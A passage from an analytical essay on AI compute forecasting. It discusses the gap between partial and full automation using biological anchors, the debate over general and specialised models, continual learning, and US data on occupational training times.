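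Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he thought the brain, like today's large AI models, approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. In principle, such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people who evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

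LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also consider the idea that human intelligence is general because people can specialise in anything, "whether it be medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing, or playing chess." They agree that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it is not very hard to write a program that plays far better.

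Most of this dispute has little bearing on the compute gap. The gap covers work that people already do for pay, so it doesn't matter how many other problems people can't solve. Hassabis's argument shows that a general system could learn any job eventually, but not how much compute that would take. Chess is more relevant because people take years to become strong players and still lose to programs that run on an ordinary computer. How hard a task is for people can therefore be a very poor guide to how hard it is for machines.

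### The case for concentrating on one field

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will beat general ones. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), which shows that no single learning or optimisation method works best on every problem. A method does well when its assumptions suit the problem. They add that a system dividing a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but the tasks can also interfere with each other. Many large models already send different inputs to different groups of parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues interpret as specialisation inside an apparently general system.

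Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It made dramatic gains with an architecture and training designed for that one problem. They doubt that an AI built to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry could match a specialised system at either task, unless it contained specialised parts. They accept that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Developers may therefore need to know less and less about proteins, but they think a system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

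The theorem gives little support to the claim about jobs. It concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, most of which have no structure that a learner could use. Paid occupations share language, arithmetic, physical objects and other people, so one method can suit nearly all of them. The argument about energy has a similar problem, because the number of occupations in the economy is finite. Dividing a budget equally among 1,000 occupations gives each a thousandth, which is a serious handicap if nothing learned for one is useful in another. Even then, if every occupation needed equal resources, the gap would be at most a factor of five.

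Goldfeder and colleagues propose something closer to the general learner than their title suggests. They want AI that can adapt to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. If developers built such a system and it learned every job quickly, the gap would be narrow, whether the skills ended up in one model or in a thousand.

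### General models against specialists

General methods have already beaten specialised programs in some fields. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go, using one learning method and no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each skill still needed its own training compute, much as Drexler's view would suggest.

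Proteins, the example Goldfeder and colleagues chose, offer a more recent test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design new protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. An internal model succeeded in 43.7 percent of attempts to build a protein around a given structural feature, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. The largest advantage was in predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, where GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent and the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

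The laboratory results were more mixed. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets, and 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 percent) did so. RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19 percent in a separate experiment. More than half of GPT-6.2's successes were on one target, and another target had only one success. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these shapes and helped choose which candidates to test, so the success rate measures the combined system. A second experiment involved redesigning the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new sequences worked. The GPT-6 models remained weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. OpenAI also warned that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers.

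A general model can match or beat specialist models in parts of a technical field, but the size of the gap between them depends on how much extra compute the field took. GPT-6 needed far more training compute than a protein specialist, so a company that only wanted protein designs might do better with the specialist. But the same training also taught GPT-6 to program and do mathematics. If its skill with proteins came mostly from that shared training, adding the field took very little extra compute.

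Developers also combine the two approaches. *AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, is a single model of text and protein sequences that replaces separate models for different protein tasks, so it is general within one speciality. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a specialised life sciences model that combines the programming and tool use of the general GPT-5.5 with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics. Like the earlier sum, this arrangement has a shared base and additional compute for each field. The gap would still be wide if plumbing added ten thousand times as much compute as the base and the less demanding fields together.

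## The view that the learner itself is the expensive part

The equal-cost calculation assumed that the base learner took 1e24 FLOP, the estimate for a human lifetime. Nobody has used that amount of compute to build a machine that learns as well as a person. People who hold a third view accept that such a machine could learn more occupations with little extra compute, but they object that the human evidence doesn't show how much compute the machine itself would need or when developers will be able to build it.

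### What an adult's quick training rests on

A trainee accountant's two years of training follow a childhood of learning, which itself depends on a brain produced by some 600 million years of evolution. The compute needed for general AI depends enormously on whether developers must match only the equivalent of the childhood or evolution as well. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated both to work out how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative model, one that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

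Her figure for a lifetime is the familiar 1e24 FLOP. For evolution, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 1e16 seconds, by the computation in all the animal brains alive at any moment, about 1e25 FLOP per second. That gives 1e41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than a lifetime. Most of the computation comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. She assumed there are about 1e21 of them, each performing around 10,000 FLOP per second.

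Cotra didn't think either figure was the best guide. Even if human learning were the right comparison, she expected machines to need about a thousand times more compute than a person. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which developers would have to supply. She then raised the estimate again, to 1e28, because companies could already afford the smaller amounts and hadn't produced a transformative model.

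She gave most of her weight to hypotheses between the two extremes. Several of these assume a roughly brain-sized neural network and differ in how much experience each lesson has to cover.

| Basis of the estimate | Median compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, lessons of seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Human genome | 3e33 | 10% |
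| Neural network, lessons of hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, lessons of months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that even evolution's total wouldn't be enough.

The row with the longest lessons matters most here, because the human argument relies on the ability to learn a new skill over several months. If developers train that ability directly, each lesson is a complete attempt to learn something over several months, and the model needs a huge number of them. That is how Cotra arrived at 1e38 FLOP. On her numbers, training this ability may take ten million times as much compute as training a model on short lessons. She thought developers might find shortcuts, such as breaking long tasks into short ones, so she gave more weight to the middle of the range.

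The evolution figure is better treated as a generous upper limit. AlphaStar played a complicated strategy game very well, yet by Cotra's estimate its entire training used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. Nothing pushed evolution to use less computation, either. The number of worms depended on how many the soil and sea could feed, and an animal's survival is a very noisy test of how well its brain works.

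Turning a FLOP estimate into a date requires a growth rate, and the one Cotra used was too low. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Going from GPT-3's roughly 1e23 FLOP to 1e34 would take about twenty years at the slower rate and just under eleven at the faster one.

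### Byrnes's case for the lifetime figure

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a single lifetime is the right comparison. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm, nobody does yet, and somebody eventually will. He says he doesn't fully believe these assumptions. If they hold, he thinks it plausible (a probability of more than about 25 percent) that training a transformative system would cost less than $10 million.

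Byrnes accepts that current models need far more data than people, but sees no reason why a different algorithm should share that weakness. He also rejects Cotra's thousandfold allowance for machines being worse than brains. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP per second is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so a further penalty counts the inefficiency twice. Byrnes expects the true factor to be below one. A laptop does vastly more work simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying two numbers than multiplying them directly. Similarly, one line of code for a sine wave might replace thirty neurons that produce a steady rhythm.

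*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to source code that programmers write, and a human lifetime to the training run. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the human genome is far too small to contain anything like the terabytes of learned parameters in a leading AI model. Evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, but most of what an adult knows has to come from the adult's own life.

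This is a good argument against treating evolution as a long training run whose results people inherit. It doesn't show that the genome was easy to find, because finding a short program can take a very long search. Cotra's genome-based estimate assumes that developers have to search for only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, and still comes to 3e33 FLOP. Saving compute depends on people working out the design through thinking and small experiments. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes is optimistic because he doubts that the brain's inherited design is too intricate for a small team of programmers to work out with some trial and error.

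Cotra treated the fact that rich companies hadn't already built such a system as evidence against the lifetime figure. Byrnes replies that nobody can run an algorithm before someone discovers it. That answers the objection, but it also means we can infer almost nothing about timing from the low figure. He doesn't say when the discovery will come, but he guesses that engineers might then need three to six years to build the tools for it, and that large-scale systems could plausibly follow within ten years.

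A discovery like this would also undermine the way forecasters convert a compute gap into years. Suppose a learner would take 1e34 FLOP with 2020 methods and 1e24 with the new one. Effective compute is measured in terms of 2020 methods, so the discovery would count as 10 orders of magnitude of progress. At METR's assumed growth rate, that much progress would otherwise take about nine years. A gap that looks very wide could therefore close soon after one discovery, without larger computers.

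### When the first fifth of the work needs no general learner

The systems that reach the 20 percent mark don't have to be general learners. If they aren't, the extra compute a general learner needs is part of the gap.

Suppose that systems trained specifically for common tasks can do the first fifth of the work at 1e26 FLOP, and that the first general learner takes 1e30. The gap is then 4 orders of magnitude, the same as Davidson's best guess, before the learner has studied any occupations. If it then learns 1,000 occupations, each using a thousandth of the learner's own training compute (1e27 FLOP), that adds another 1e30, so the total is 2e30 and the gap is 4.3 orders of magnitude. Going from 200 occupations to 1,000 accounts for only 0.2 of that. In this example, breadth adds little, and most of the gap comes from training the general learner.

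Making copies doesn't help here. The largest training run at the start is 1e26 FLOP, and no number of copies of the systems that exist then produces the learner. Copying did remove the gap when the same base learner existed at both the start and the end.

So the claim that a general learner needs little compute is different from the claim that the gap is narrow. The first implies the second if AI can't do a fifth of the work without a general learner, because the learner's compute is then used before the gap begins. It also implies a narrow gap if the learner needs only a few times as much compute as the systems that did the early work. On Byrnes's assumptions, the learner could need less compute than those systems. If it took 1e24 FLOP, and learning each of the 1,000 occupations took as much compute as it takes a human, the total would be 1.5e25 FLOP, less than the 1e26 that the earlier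 systems used.

Cotra gave some reasons to expect the early work to come first. She thought models trained on short lessons could do, or greatly speed up, more than 5 percent of economically valuable labour. Her examples included customer service, scheduling, routine programming, checking citations, and factory jobs such as tying knots and folding. For customer service, developers could train a language model on general text, then on call transcripts, and then improve it with customers' ratings. The model would not need to learn a new trade. However, 5 percent is well short of 20, and speeding up a job is easier than doing it.

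Patel concedes much of this in his 2026 essay. Many office tasks are common, so developers can train a model on them in advance. The model can then use the skill in billions of sessions, so it hardly matters that the training is absurdly wasteful by human standards. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a machine that does so can still earn back the cost.

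Trenton Bricken of Anthropic went much further, telling Patel that even if AI research stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. If he was right, developers would need a general learner only for the remaining work. Patel disagreed in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, guessing that the models of the time would eliminate less than 25 percent of white-collar employment. But he thought they could automate many more individual tasks. Davidson's 20 percent threshold is a share of tasks, so even on Patel's view, systems without human-like learning might get fairly close to it.

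### What Patel thinks is missing

Patel's June 2025 essay explains why he still hired people for work that language models could apparently do. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing what the audience liked and what excited him. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and find small improvements as they practise.

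He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying for the first time. No student learns to play, however good the notes become. The comparison fits physical skills and matters of taste better than something like a company's expense rules, which a new employee can learn from a page of notes.

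In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) used AI companies' spending as evidence. They were paying for large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, artificial workplaces in which a model practises using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might use. He argued that most of this spending would be pointless if the companies expected to have a human-like learner soon.

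Patel considers the reply that it is more efficient to teach a skill once and share it among all copies of an AI. He agrees about browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs also require much knowledge specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said this was a standard image-recognition problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because it would make no sense to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task.

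Counting every workplace as a separate occupation raises the number of things to learn from 1,000 to millions, but the factor-of-five limit in the equal-compute calculation holds for any number. The larger number matters much more for systems that need a special training programme for each task, because people have to design every one.

Robotics is Patel's clearest example. With very little practice, people can operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them. The motors and cameras must therefore be good enough for that work, and the robots lack a mind that learns to use them as quickly as a person does. He concludes that a human-like learner would largely solve robotics. For now, companies have to send people into a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry.

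The inference is strongest for jobs that remote operators already do well, because a robot that is slow or clumsy under human control will still be slow or clumsy with a better learner. Running that learner may also take too much compute. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects that whatever is missing for human-like learning will itself take more compute, and that a system able to learn driving as people do might be too big for a car's computer.

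Simply enlarging present models probably won't buy this kind of learner. Patel's argument in 2026 uses the standard formula for how language models improve, in which the error is roughly a fixed floor plus two separate terms:

error = floor + (term that shrinks with model size) + (term that shrinks with data)

Making the model infinitely large removes the size term from the formula but leaves the data term unchanged. With published values for the constants, such a model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. Patel estimates that humans need thousands to millions of times less data than models do. But the formula describes the main training phase, and a trained model may learn much faster from what it reads during a session.

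Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation, which it has to keep updating. They consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. If they are right, no amount of preparation can replace learning on the job. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters, smaller than Patel's estimate of about 5 trillion for leading models, so they evidently don't expect the missing part to come from sheer size.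 So far this is a research plan, with no measurement of how much compute a general learner would need.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting human writing. Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitating this writing, however well, cannot teach a model to keep learning as people do, even though people write some of it while they are learning.

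Byrnes imagines a program that starts out playing the video game *Breakout* at random and improves over a million rounds of trial and error, changing its internal parameters as it goes. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained on the whole process to predict each move. Then its own parameters are frozen. To keep imitating the program, the transformer has to work out, using only temporary calculations, what a million changes to the program's parameters would have done. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do this is to run the original learning algorithm, in which case the system is no longer imitating.

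He applies the same reasoning to a person. A model may be able to imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that already appears in its training data. But it can't imitate the process that changed him, at least not well enough to follow him for years into a field that nobody has written about. In another thought experiment, he removes all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then gives the model a textbook on it. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject, because it processes the text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many unfamiliar ideas, each depending on the last, it can work through before producing the next word.

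A commenter replied that a model can write notes as it works. Each note carries the result of the last layer back to the first, so the number of steps has no fixed limit, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading. Byrnes answered that the notes only add more text to the textbook. A person who keeps a notebook understands it later because her brain has changed, and the same notebook wouldn't help her earlier self much. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but thought that larger ones might pass. As far as either of them knew, nobody had tried it.

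The dispute matters less for existing occupations than for new science. Accountancy, nursing and plumbing all have textbooks, and models have already trained on them. In an ordinary job, a model still has to learn how one particular workplace operates, which is closer to Joe's month of study than to inventing linear algebra. But Byrnes does expect models to struggle with a company's strange, tangled private software. He also thinks that reinforcement learning, like imitation, can't teach a model with frozen parameters to do the work of a separate learning algorithm. A system that keeps collecting data and changing its own parameters would count as a real continual learner if it worked, but he doesn't believe that language models, left to themselves, could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own parameters.

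### Longer contexts, better notes and further training

Developers may not need to reproduce human learning if another method gives the same result. Patel describes one possibility in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive. If a model could hold six months of experience in its context window, the material it can consult while working, it might become just as useful without changing its parameters.

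Patel's main objection is memory. In Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, each token (a word or piece of a word) takes up 320 kilobytes while it is in the context. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 1,000 working hours takes in about 2 million words, which would need roughly 640 gigabytes for a single employee. An hour of video uses about a million tokens, so 1,000 hours would need around 320 terabytes. These totals overstate the problem, because newer designs compress the context and a worker doesn't need a perfect record of every meeting. They still show why Patel thinks learning eventually has to go back into the parameters.

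He describes a method for doing that, called on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session, the model with the accumulated context acts as a teacher, and developers train the original model to make the same predictions without that context. This doesn't require a clear right answer, and it gives feedback on every word. More speculatively, a model could build simulations of the work it has seen and practise in them overnight. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, plays dozens of simulated games for each step it takes in the real one, so it could probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, though an office is much harder to simulate.

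Others expect simpler methods to achieve a lot. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and better use of long contexts will make a plain version of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay that people mostly learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Machines are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree, and machines are improving at both. He also expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do.

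Patel finds that order of events implausible because he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover an algorithm that researchers have failed to find for decades. But a system can help to design an ability it lacks, just as engineers design aircraft without being able to fly. If Greenblatt is right, partial automation would help to develop the general learner, and the gap could close much sooner than its size suggests.

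Forecasts of when continual learning will arrive differ by years. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning was a major obstacle. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* suggests that the dates are so uncertain because major gains would need a new algorithm, which is much harder to predict than the results of adding compute.

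The general learner may also emerge gradually. The *AI 2027* co-author described companies retraining models on workplace data every week and later every day, gradually replacing clumsy methods with better ones. By December 2025, Patel expected an early version from some company within a year or so and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years after that. Systems at the 20 percent mark might then already learn on the job, but much more slowly than people. The size of the gap would depend on how much compute it took to turn a poor learner into a good one, which Cotra's lifetime and evolution figures don't measure.

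## How long occupations take to learn

The case for a narrow gap depends partly on the premise that an adult can become competent in almost any occupation after fairly short training. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has the most detailed figures on this, because it regularly asks employers what their jobs require. It estimates the minimum preparation a worker needs to do a job at a basic level, which is a much lower standard than mastery.

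The estimate adds up vocational education, credentials, earlier work experience and training on the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts the totals into nine levels, from four hours or less to more than ten years. General schooling doesn't count, so a high school diploma adds nothing and a bachelor's degree adds only the two or three years that the Bureau treats as vocational. Leaving out general schooling makes roughly the distinction between the base learner and occupational training.

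### From four hours to more than ten years

Just over a third of American workers have jobs that take a month or less to learn. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024), 1.7 percent needed only a short demonstration and another 34.2 percent needed up to a month. The second group included nearly all cashiers and most waiters. In 2022, 53.7 percent of workers needed more than a year, according to the Bureau's *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023). Vercillo, Aliff and Yent report that 34 percent needed a month or less that year, so about 12 percent needed between a month and a year.

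| Preparation needed | Share of workers | Survey year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 hours | 1.7% | 2024 |
| Over 4 hours, up to 1 month | 34.2% | 2024 |
| Over 1 month, up to 1 year | about 12% | 2022 |
| Over 1 year | 53.7% | 2022 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2017) put 19.1 percent of workers in jobs that take two to four years to learn, and the trade magazine ISHN's *Occupational requirements in the US 2016* put 15.7 percent in jobs that take four to ten years. If those shares still held in 2022, that would leave about 19 percent of workers in jobs that take either one to two years or more than ten. This estimate is rough because the Bureau changed its procedures after 2017, and its *Occupational Requirements Survey Technical Note* advises against comparing years.

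In 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 57.1 percent of architectural and engineering managers and 56.9 percent of chief executives needed more than a decade of preparation. Ngo's example of someone who needs "little further training", a chief executive, therefore comes from one of the occupations that take longest to enter. Most of the chief executives' preparation time was earlier work experience, which averaged about eight and a half years.

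These are shares of workers, but the effective FLOP gap weights tasks by earnings. Jobs that people learn in a month usually pay less than average. If the 35.9 percent of workers in such jobs earned a little over half the average wage, they would account for about 20 percent of earnings, which is also where the gap starts.

But AI may not reach those jobs first, because most of them are physical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength and specific vocational preparation up to 1 month* reports that in 2023 only 3.6 percent of workers had a sedentary job that can be learned within a month. Sedentary jobs made up 29.3 percent of all jobs, so about one in eight of them could be learned that quickly, compared with more than two in five of the rest. A system that starts with office work would mostly be doing jobs that take people more than a month to learn.

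The number of occupations matters as well as the time each one takes to learn. *The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work*, a study of the same survey, counts 831 detailed occupations, not far from the 1,000 in the equal-cost calculation. The smallest 416 employ 4.6 percent of workers and often need specialised training. A developer who taught an AI every occupation would use at least half the training budget, and probably more, on these 416. An AI that only had to perform nearly all tasks could leave many of them out.

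The Department of Labor also maintains O*NET, a database that sorts occupations into five job zones by the preparation they need. Zone 1 covers up to three months, Zone 2 up to a year, Zone 3 one to two years, Zone 4 two to four years and Zone 5 more than four. These boundaries are loose. O*NET's example for Zone 3 is an electrician with three or four years of apprenticeship, and half of electricians in the 2017 survey fell in the band from four to ten years.

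The two sources also differ on education. *The Requirements of Jobs* (Gittleman, Monaco and Nestoriak, 2018) compared a 2015 trial of the employer survey with O*NET, which relies largely on workers' descriptions of their own jobs. Employers required no degree or diploma for 31 percent of jobs, while in O*NET only 14 percent were below high school level. About 10 percent of jobs in O*NET were above a bachelor's degree, twice the employers' figure. Workers may overstate what their jobs demand, or employers may not know what the jobs demand. Either way, a reported requirement is an imperfect measure of how long the work takes to learn.

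### Learning time and waiting time

Most of the recorded preparation happens before a worker is hired. The average job in 2022 required 1,021 days of prior work experience, nearly three years, but only 32 hours of on-the-job training (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The average job required 1,021 days of prior work experience in 2022*, 2023). Someone with three years' experience has spent most of that time working, and may have learned the essentials in the first six months. Employers also ask for experience because it shows that a person turns up, gets on with colleagues and doesn't quit.

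Degrees can also show employers who is able. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that education can raise wages even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. AI developers wouldn't need to reproduce the part of a degree that only demonstrates ability, because they can test an AI directly.

Licensing adds another kind of delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 35.3 million licence holders among 163.5 million employed Americans, a little over a fifth. A licence may require a fixed number of hours even from someone who learns in half the time, and candidates may wait months for a course or an exam. Waiting uses no training compute, though a regulator could also make a machine's owner wait.

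Training time divides differently across regulated occupations. An American electrician usually serves an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year and some classroom teaching. Much of the work is ordinary wiring done under supervision. An air traffic controller spends a few months at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy and then typically two or three years qualifying at one tower or radar centre, partly because each has its own airspace and procedures. A controller who transfers has to qualify again at the new facility.

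Surgeons take the longest to train. After college they spend four years in medical school and at least five in residency, the supervised hospital work that qualifies them to practise alone. Residents may work up to 80 hours a week, so five years can come to nearly 20,000 hours. At the median estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain, those hours take about 7e22 FLOP, or 7 percent of the 1e24 for a human lifetime. If a machine learns as efficiently as a person, even one of the longest trainings in the economy would take much less compute than growing up does.

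### What practice explains

Research on expertise is mostly about excellence, not basic competence, but it bears on whether hours of practice are a good measure of how much learning a skill takes. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues studied violinists at a music academy in Berlin. They compared ten students whom the teachers considered the best, ten good ones and ten who were training to be music teachers. They estimated from the students' recollections that by age 18 the best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours, the good ones for 5,300 and the future teachers for 3,400. Ericsson concluded that differences between experts and other adults mostly reflect years of deliberate practice, meaning effortful exercises designed to correct weaknesses.

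The study couldn't show that practice caused the whole difference. Children who improve quickly may enjoy practising more and get better teachers, and people who practised for years and then gave up weren't at the academy to be studied. When Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the study in 2019 with tighter controls, the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, though both groups had practised much more than the least accomplished.

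In a 2014 meta-analysis, Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of practice to calculate how much of the variation in people's performance was associated with differences in accumulated deliberate practice.

| Field | Variation associated with practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | under 1% |

The studies in the last row covered people who had already qualified, so they compared people with a lot of training to people with a bit more. They aren't evidence that professionals can do without practice. There were also few studies of professions, and it is hard to say which of a salesperson's or a programmer's hours count as deliberate practice.

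The figures show that people who put in similar hours end up with very different levels of skill. How hard a job is to learn therefore depends on both the average time it takes and how many people could learn it in that time.

### Who gets through training

Pass rates for job training come from people who chose the work and were admitted to it, not from random adults. In the mid-2020s, roughly a third of trainees at the air traffic control academy failed to finish, although they had already passed an aptitude test. A 2017 review by Zeyad Khoushhal and colleagues found that about 18 percent of general surgery residents left their programmes, most commonly because of the job's effect on their lives rather than a lack of skill. Well under half of registered apprentices in the United States complete their apprenticeships, and many of the others leave for better pay elsewhere. A dropout rate is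 therefore an upper limit on the share of entrants who couldn't learn the work.

Military records from the Second World War come closer to showing what happens without strict selection. The US Army Air Forces gave would-be pilots a set of aptitude tests and scored them from 1 to 9. In figures the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1947, about 4 percent of candidates with the top score failed primary flight training, compared with about 77 percent of those with the lowest. All were young men who wanted to fly. The course had a fixed length, so some who failed might have passed with more time. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that any adult can learn any job in the usual time.

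The evidence supports a weaker form of the premise. Employers fill most jobs without anything like pilot selection, and the third of workers whose jobs take a month to learn are a strong example. For demanding occupations, the evidence shows only that some people can learn each one. Those who can learn surgery may not be those who can learn air traffic control, but the argument depends on a single kind of learner that can learn both.

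The compute of one successful lifetime leaves out people who train for a demanding skill and fail, but counting their training requires only a small correction. If a third of trainees fail, each success takes one and a half training courses, or fewer if those who fail leave early. Even if only one in ten passed, the training compute per success would be at most ten times as large.

The correction could be much larger if the hardest jobs require a rare brain rather than rare training. Suppose only one person in a thousand could learn them, and developers had to train a thousand base learners at 1e24 FLOP each to find one as good. The search would take 1e27 FLOP. If an ordinary base learner were enough for the first fifth of the work, the search alone would create a gap of about 3 orders of magnitude.

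That is probably far too pessimistic. Two AI training runs with the same design and data usually produce systems of similar ability, unlike two children, so developers don't have to rely on luck. They can compare designs in small experiments before paying for a large run, much as the aptitude tests identified likely failures before they flew. They also need to find a good learner only once. But the objection is right that an average lifetime is the wrong measure for work that the average person can't learn. Matching the people who do that work might take a better base learner, and nobody knows how much more compute that would need.

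### A sum with unequal costs

The calculation that assumed equal training compute for every occupation could never produce a gap wider than a factor of five. This illustration keeps its base of 1e24 FLOP and its 1,000 occupations of equal economic weight, but uses unequal training times, loosely based on the American figures. Here, 200 occupations take one month each to learn and the other 800 take four years. At 2,000 hours a year and 1e15 FLOP per second, a month requires 6e20 FLOP and four years require about 2.9e22.

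start point: 1e24 + (200 × 6e20) ≈ 1.1e24 FLOP

end point: 1.1e24 + (800 × 2.9e22) ≈ 2.4e25 FLOP

The end point now takes about 22 times as much compute as the start point, a gap of 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gap was 0.6 OOMs when every occupation was assumed to take the same compute to learn. At METR's assumed growth rate, crossing the gap would now take about fourteen months instead of six or seven. Assuming four years for each of the 800 occupations is on the high side, since many jobs that take more than a year to learn take less than four.

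Long apprenticeships therefore widen the gap, but they don't bring it close to Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude. Poor learning efficiency widens it further, by an amount that depends on where the machine is inefficient.

| Compute per occupation, compared with a person | Start point (FLOP) | End point (FLOP) | Ratio | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | 1.1e24 | 2.4e25 | 22 | 1.3 |
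| 10 times for all | 2.2e24 | 2.3e26 | about 105 | 2.0 |
| 100 times for all | 1.3e25 | 2.3e27 | about 180 | 2.3 |
| 100 times for the long ones only | 1.1e24 | 2.3e27 | about 2,000 | 3.3 |
| 500 times for the long ones only | 1.1e24 | 1.2e28 | about 10,000 | 4.0 |

If the machine is equally inefficient at everything, the gap can't exceed a factor of about 190, the ratio between the training compute for the two jobs when both amounts are large enough to make the base negligible. For the gap to reach 4 OOMs, the machine would have to learn a job that takes people a month with no more compute than a person uses, and one that takes four years with roughly 500 times as much as a person uses. This is conceivable, because Cotra's estimates rise steeply with the length of each lesson, and the four-year job may involve longer lessons. But the extra gap would then come from a weakness of the machine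 rather than from how long people take to learn the jobs.

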